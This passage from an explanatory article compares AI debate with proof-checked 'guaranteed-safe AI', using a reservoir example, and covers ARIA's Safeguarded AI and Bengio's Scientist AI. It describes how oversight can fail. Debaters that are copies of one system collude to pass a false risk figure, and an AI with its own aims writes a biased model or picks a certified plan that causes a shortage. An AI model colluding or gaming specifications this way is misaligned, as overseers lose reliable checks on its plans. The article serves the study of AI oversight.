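| Typical failure | The opponent misses an error or has a reason to ignore it | Nobody finds a proof, or the bound is too loose to approve any plan |

The most important difference is in what the two approaches assume about AI systems. Suppose both debaters favor keeping the gates shut, perhaps because they are copies of one system with an unintended preference. Alice says the risk is 9%, Bob doesn't object, and the judge accepts a false figure. A proof checker would reject that figure regardless of the debaters' preferences.

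But a valid proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the model, whatever the motives of the AI system that produced the proof. If that system also writes the model, it can still bias the result, for example by leaving out rainy spells. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and surrounding assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so she wants people to audit those carefully. She also points out that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them. For example, a proof about last year's gate software wouldn't cover this year's update.

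An AI system with its own aims could also pick, from the plans that meet the specification, the one that best serves those aims. The reservoir specification limits only the risk of an overflow, so a system that aimed to cause a shortage in the town could propose releasing the water and supply a valid certificate.

Debate can handle questions that a proof checker can't assess because nobody has written them in a formal language. For example, two debaters can present a human judge with evidence about whether the river gauge was reliable in the 1990s, or whether a hydrologist has good reasons for assuming rainy spells. Debate also requires much less preparation if the simulator is an ordinary program not designed for proofs, since the judge only needs to be able to redo one of its steps.

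### Combining the two

Several published proposals would use one method to support the other. The *Topological Debate Framework* takes its simulators from guaranteed-safe AI and has debaters set the level of detail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to criticise proposed specifications and find cases where two candidates differ. For example, "the level never reaches 10" and "the level is below 10 at every midnight" may look interchangeable, but only the second holds on a wet day when the water rises from 7 to 10 by midday and falls to 9 by midnight. Ammann's programme is funding tools that would help people find such cases and hidden assumptions.

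The idea of having two opposed debaters do this criticism is inferred from how debate works; Dalrymple and colleagues do not propose it. One debater would defend the model, and the other would look for faults and be rewarded for each one the judge confirms. A prover would work out what follows from the model only after the faults were fixed, because a proof about the old model may not hold for the corrected one.

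Debate could also replace proof where proof is too expensive, which is again an inference. The operator might have a proof about the small program that controls the gates, and use debate to check runs of a simulator of the whole valley, for which nobody could find a certificate. The debated part would then limit how much confidence the operator could have in the whole. Suppose a proof puts the risk of an overflow at no more than 9.8%, provided that the dam upstream releases nothing. A debate supports that assumption, and past debates of this kind have been right 95% of the time. If the operator allows for an overflow whenever the assumption is false, the overall risk is at most

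$$0.95 \times 9.8\% + 5\% \approx 14.3\%.$$

The figure of 14.3% is just under the 15% limit. If past debates had been right only 94% of the time, it would be 15.2% and the plan would fail. More than a third of the 14.3% comes from possible errors in the debate, which no improvement to the proof would remove.

*AI Safety* (2026) instead proposes combining an AI system that predicts the consequences of actions with independent verification and operational controls. The predictor would anticipate risks, and the other components would check and act on them.

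### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

The main objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that physical and social systems are too complicated for a proof about a model to be much use in reality. For instance, a proof that a DNA synthesiser's software rejects every sequence on a list doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, or someone who opens the machine and replaces the software. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They propose extending proofs to the hardware itself, including sensors that would detect tampering, but this requires accurate models of both the sensors and the tampering.

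Delgrange raises a related problem for methods that build verification into an AI system's training. Each method either needs an accurate model of the dangers, needs full knowledge of how the environment behaves, or doesn't scale to large problems. Delgrange argues that these assumptions "collapse" in open-ended settings, so the methods are of limited use where guarantees are most needed.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty. They also reply that the most worrying AI systems are ones that could carry out complicated plans reliably. They argue that if such a system can exist, the world must be predictable enough for people to build sufficiently accurate models of it.

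This reply is weaker than it looks. A system trying to flood the valley needs to predict the results of only one plan and can correct its course as it goes, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way the valley might flood. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit, like whatever AlphaFold has learned about proteins. If dangerous planners existed, they would therefore show that accurate prediction is possible, but not that people could have an equally accurate model that they could read.

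They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. This is true, but some approaches rely on far fewer. For instance, releasing 2 units whenever the reservoir reaches level 8 prevents an overflow whatever $q$ is, as long as the gauge and gates work and the water can't rise too fast. A sensible reply to the objection is therefore to look for plans whose safety depends on only a few facts, and then to model those facts well.

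Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for models based on physics, where the specification can require that the system never leave the conditions in which current theories are known to be accurate. The verifier then has to prove that the system stays within this domain of validity. At the reservoir, a plan would have to keep the level between 3 and 8 with high probability, because the engineers have tested the model only for starting levels in that range.

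Delgrange proposes having an AI system learn the model while a verifier tracks how far the model can be trusted. One existing method, safe policy improvement, accepts a change of plan only if it is certified as an improvement in all the models that fit the data. It needs a lot of data, though, and doesn't scale to general problems. Delgrange also proposes that a language model write small world models as programs. An automatic checker would test each program against a specification and return it with any counterexamples. These steps would reveal contradictions between a program and its specification, but they would reveal a false belief about the valley only if the system also collected data there.

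Ammann has more modest aims for scientific models, such as those of climate, epidemics or whole economies. Her goal there is models that people can audit and use more easily, "not certified autonomy", and she says this may mean verifying consistency instead of correctness. Many questions about a policy's consequences depend on these kinds of model. Guaranteed-safe AI may be able to show that such a model's forecast follows from its assumptions, and a debate about an agreed model can show the same.

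### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann's plan describes Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. According to Ammann, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations were meant to build support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

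The programme has since changed course twice. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) why he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI systems. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, and he expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to its tools for modelling and proof.

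In 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but rapid progress disproved its assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that an early international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. She took over as director, Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and the programme turned to cybersecurity.

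This change doesn't show that physical systems are impossible to model, since ARIA gave other reasons for it, including the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for secure software. But the cancelled phase would have provided some of the best evidence on whether such systems can be modelled. A project on computer security can't replace it, because programmers already know the rules their software runs on.

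Existing results are also strongest for software. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme called HACMS, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. One of these components was seL4, the core of an operating system. The proofs showed that the software behaved correctly, but they did not cover whether the helicopter would fly safely in a storm. They also took a great deal of work, which increased steeply with the size of the system. The current programme hopes that AI will greatly reduce this work.

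The closest thing to a reservoir in the programme is a project on medicine supplies. According to ARIA, its researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses for AI. They are now working with companies to build and test tools. This work is useful preparation, but it hasn't yet shown that a guarantee holds in a working supply chain.

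By late September 2026, some of the programme's theory projects had closed and others were still running, including one on certificates similar to the table of risk limits above. ARIA was also inviting applications on its *Funded projects* page for work on security-critical software. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann's plan still lists credible demonstrations on important systems as a goal for the programme's lifetime.

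### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, is pursuing a different version of the idea at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely events are and has no goals of its own. A guardrail could use these estimates to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. In guaranteed-safe AI, a proof checker can verify a proof whatever the motives of the AI system that wrote it. Scientist AI is instead supposed to have no motives that could distort its predictions.

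*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes two features that should make this possible. First, the training data distinguish "an engineer wrote that the dam is safe" from "the dam is safe". The system learns to explain why people write what they do, so it is less likely to imitate their aims. Second, training never rewards the system for what happens after someone uses its predictions. It can predict that publishing a flood warning will make farmers fill their tanks, but its reward doesn't depend on whether they do.

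Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the probability is at most one in a million.

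These figures are invented, and the argument depends on $R$ being very small. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because they consider only harms that need many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan required a predictor to understate the risk on 30 questions, and each error were independently as likely to go one way as the other, the chance of understating all 30 would be about one in a billion. But a single mistaken belief, such as that rainy days never come in runs, could make all 30 answers too low.

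The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes. At the reservoir, a single forecast that puts the risk at 10.4% when it is really 17.6% could be enough to lead to the valley being flooded, without any hidden goal. Even a perfectly disinterested predictor would need data that reveal the relevant dangers, such as the dam upstream.

Debaters could use Scientist AI as a source of models, though this is an inference. A predictor with no stake in the outcome would have no incentive to bias the agreed model, so the debaters could concentrate on finding accidental errors in it.

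How far anyone can build such a system is still unclear. The paper sets out requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data, but no finished algorithm for doing it. Training must also ignore the consequences of predictions, which the paper describes as hard to test from a system's outputs. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper's result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

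LawZero now has much more money for this work. In July 2026, Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the main components of Scientist AI at scale. In September, the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money will pay for more researchers and computing power. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models.
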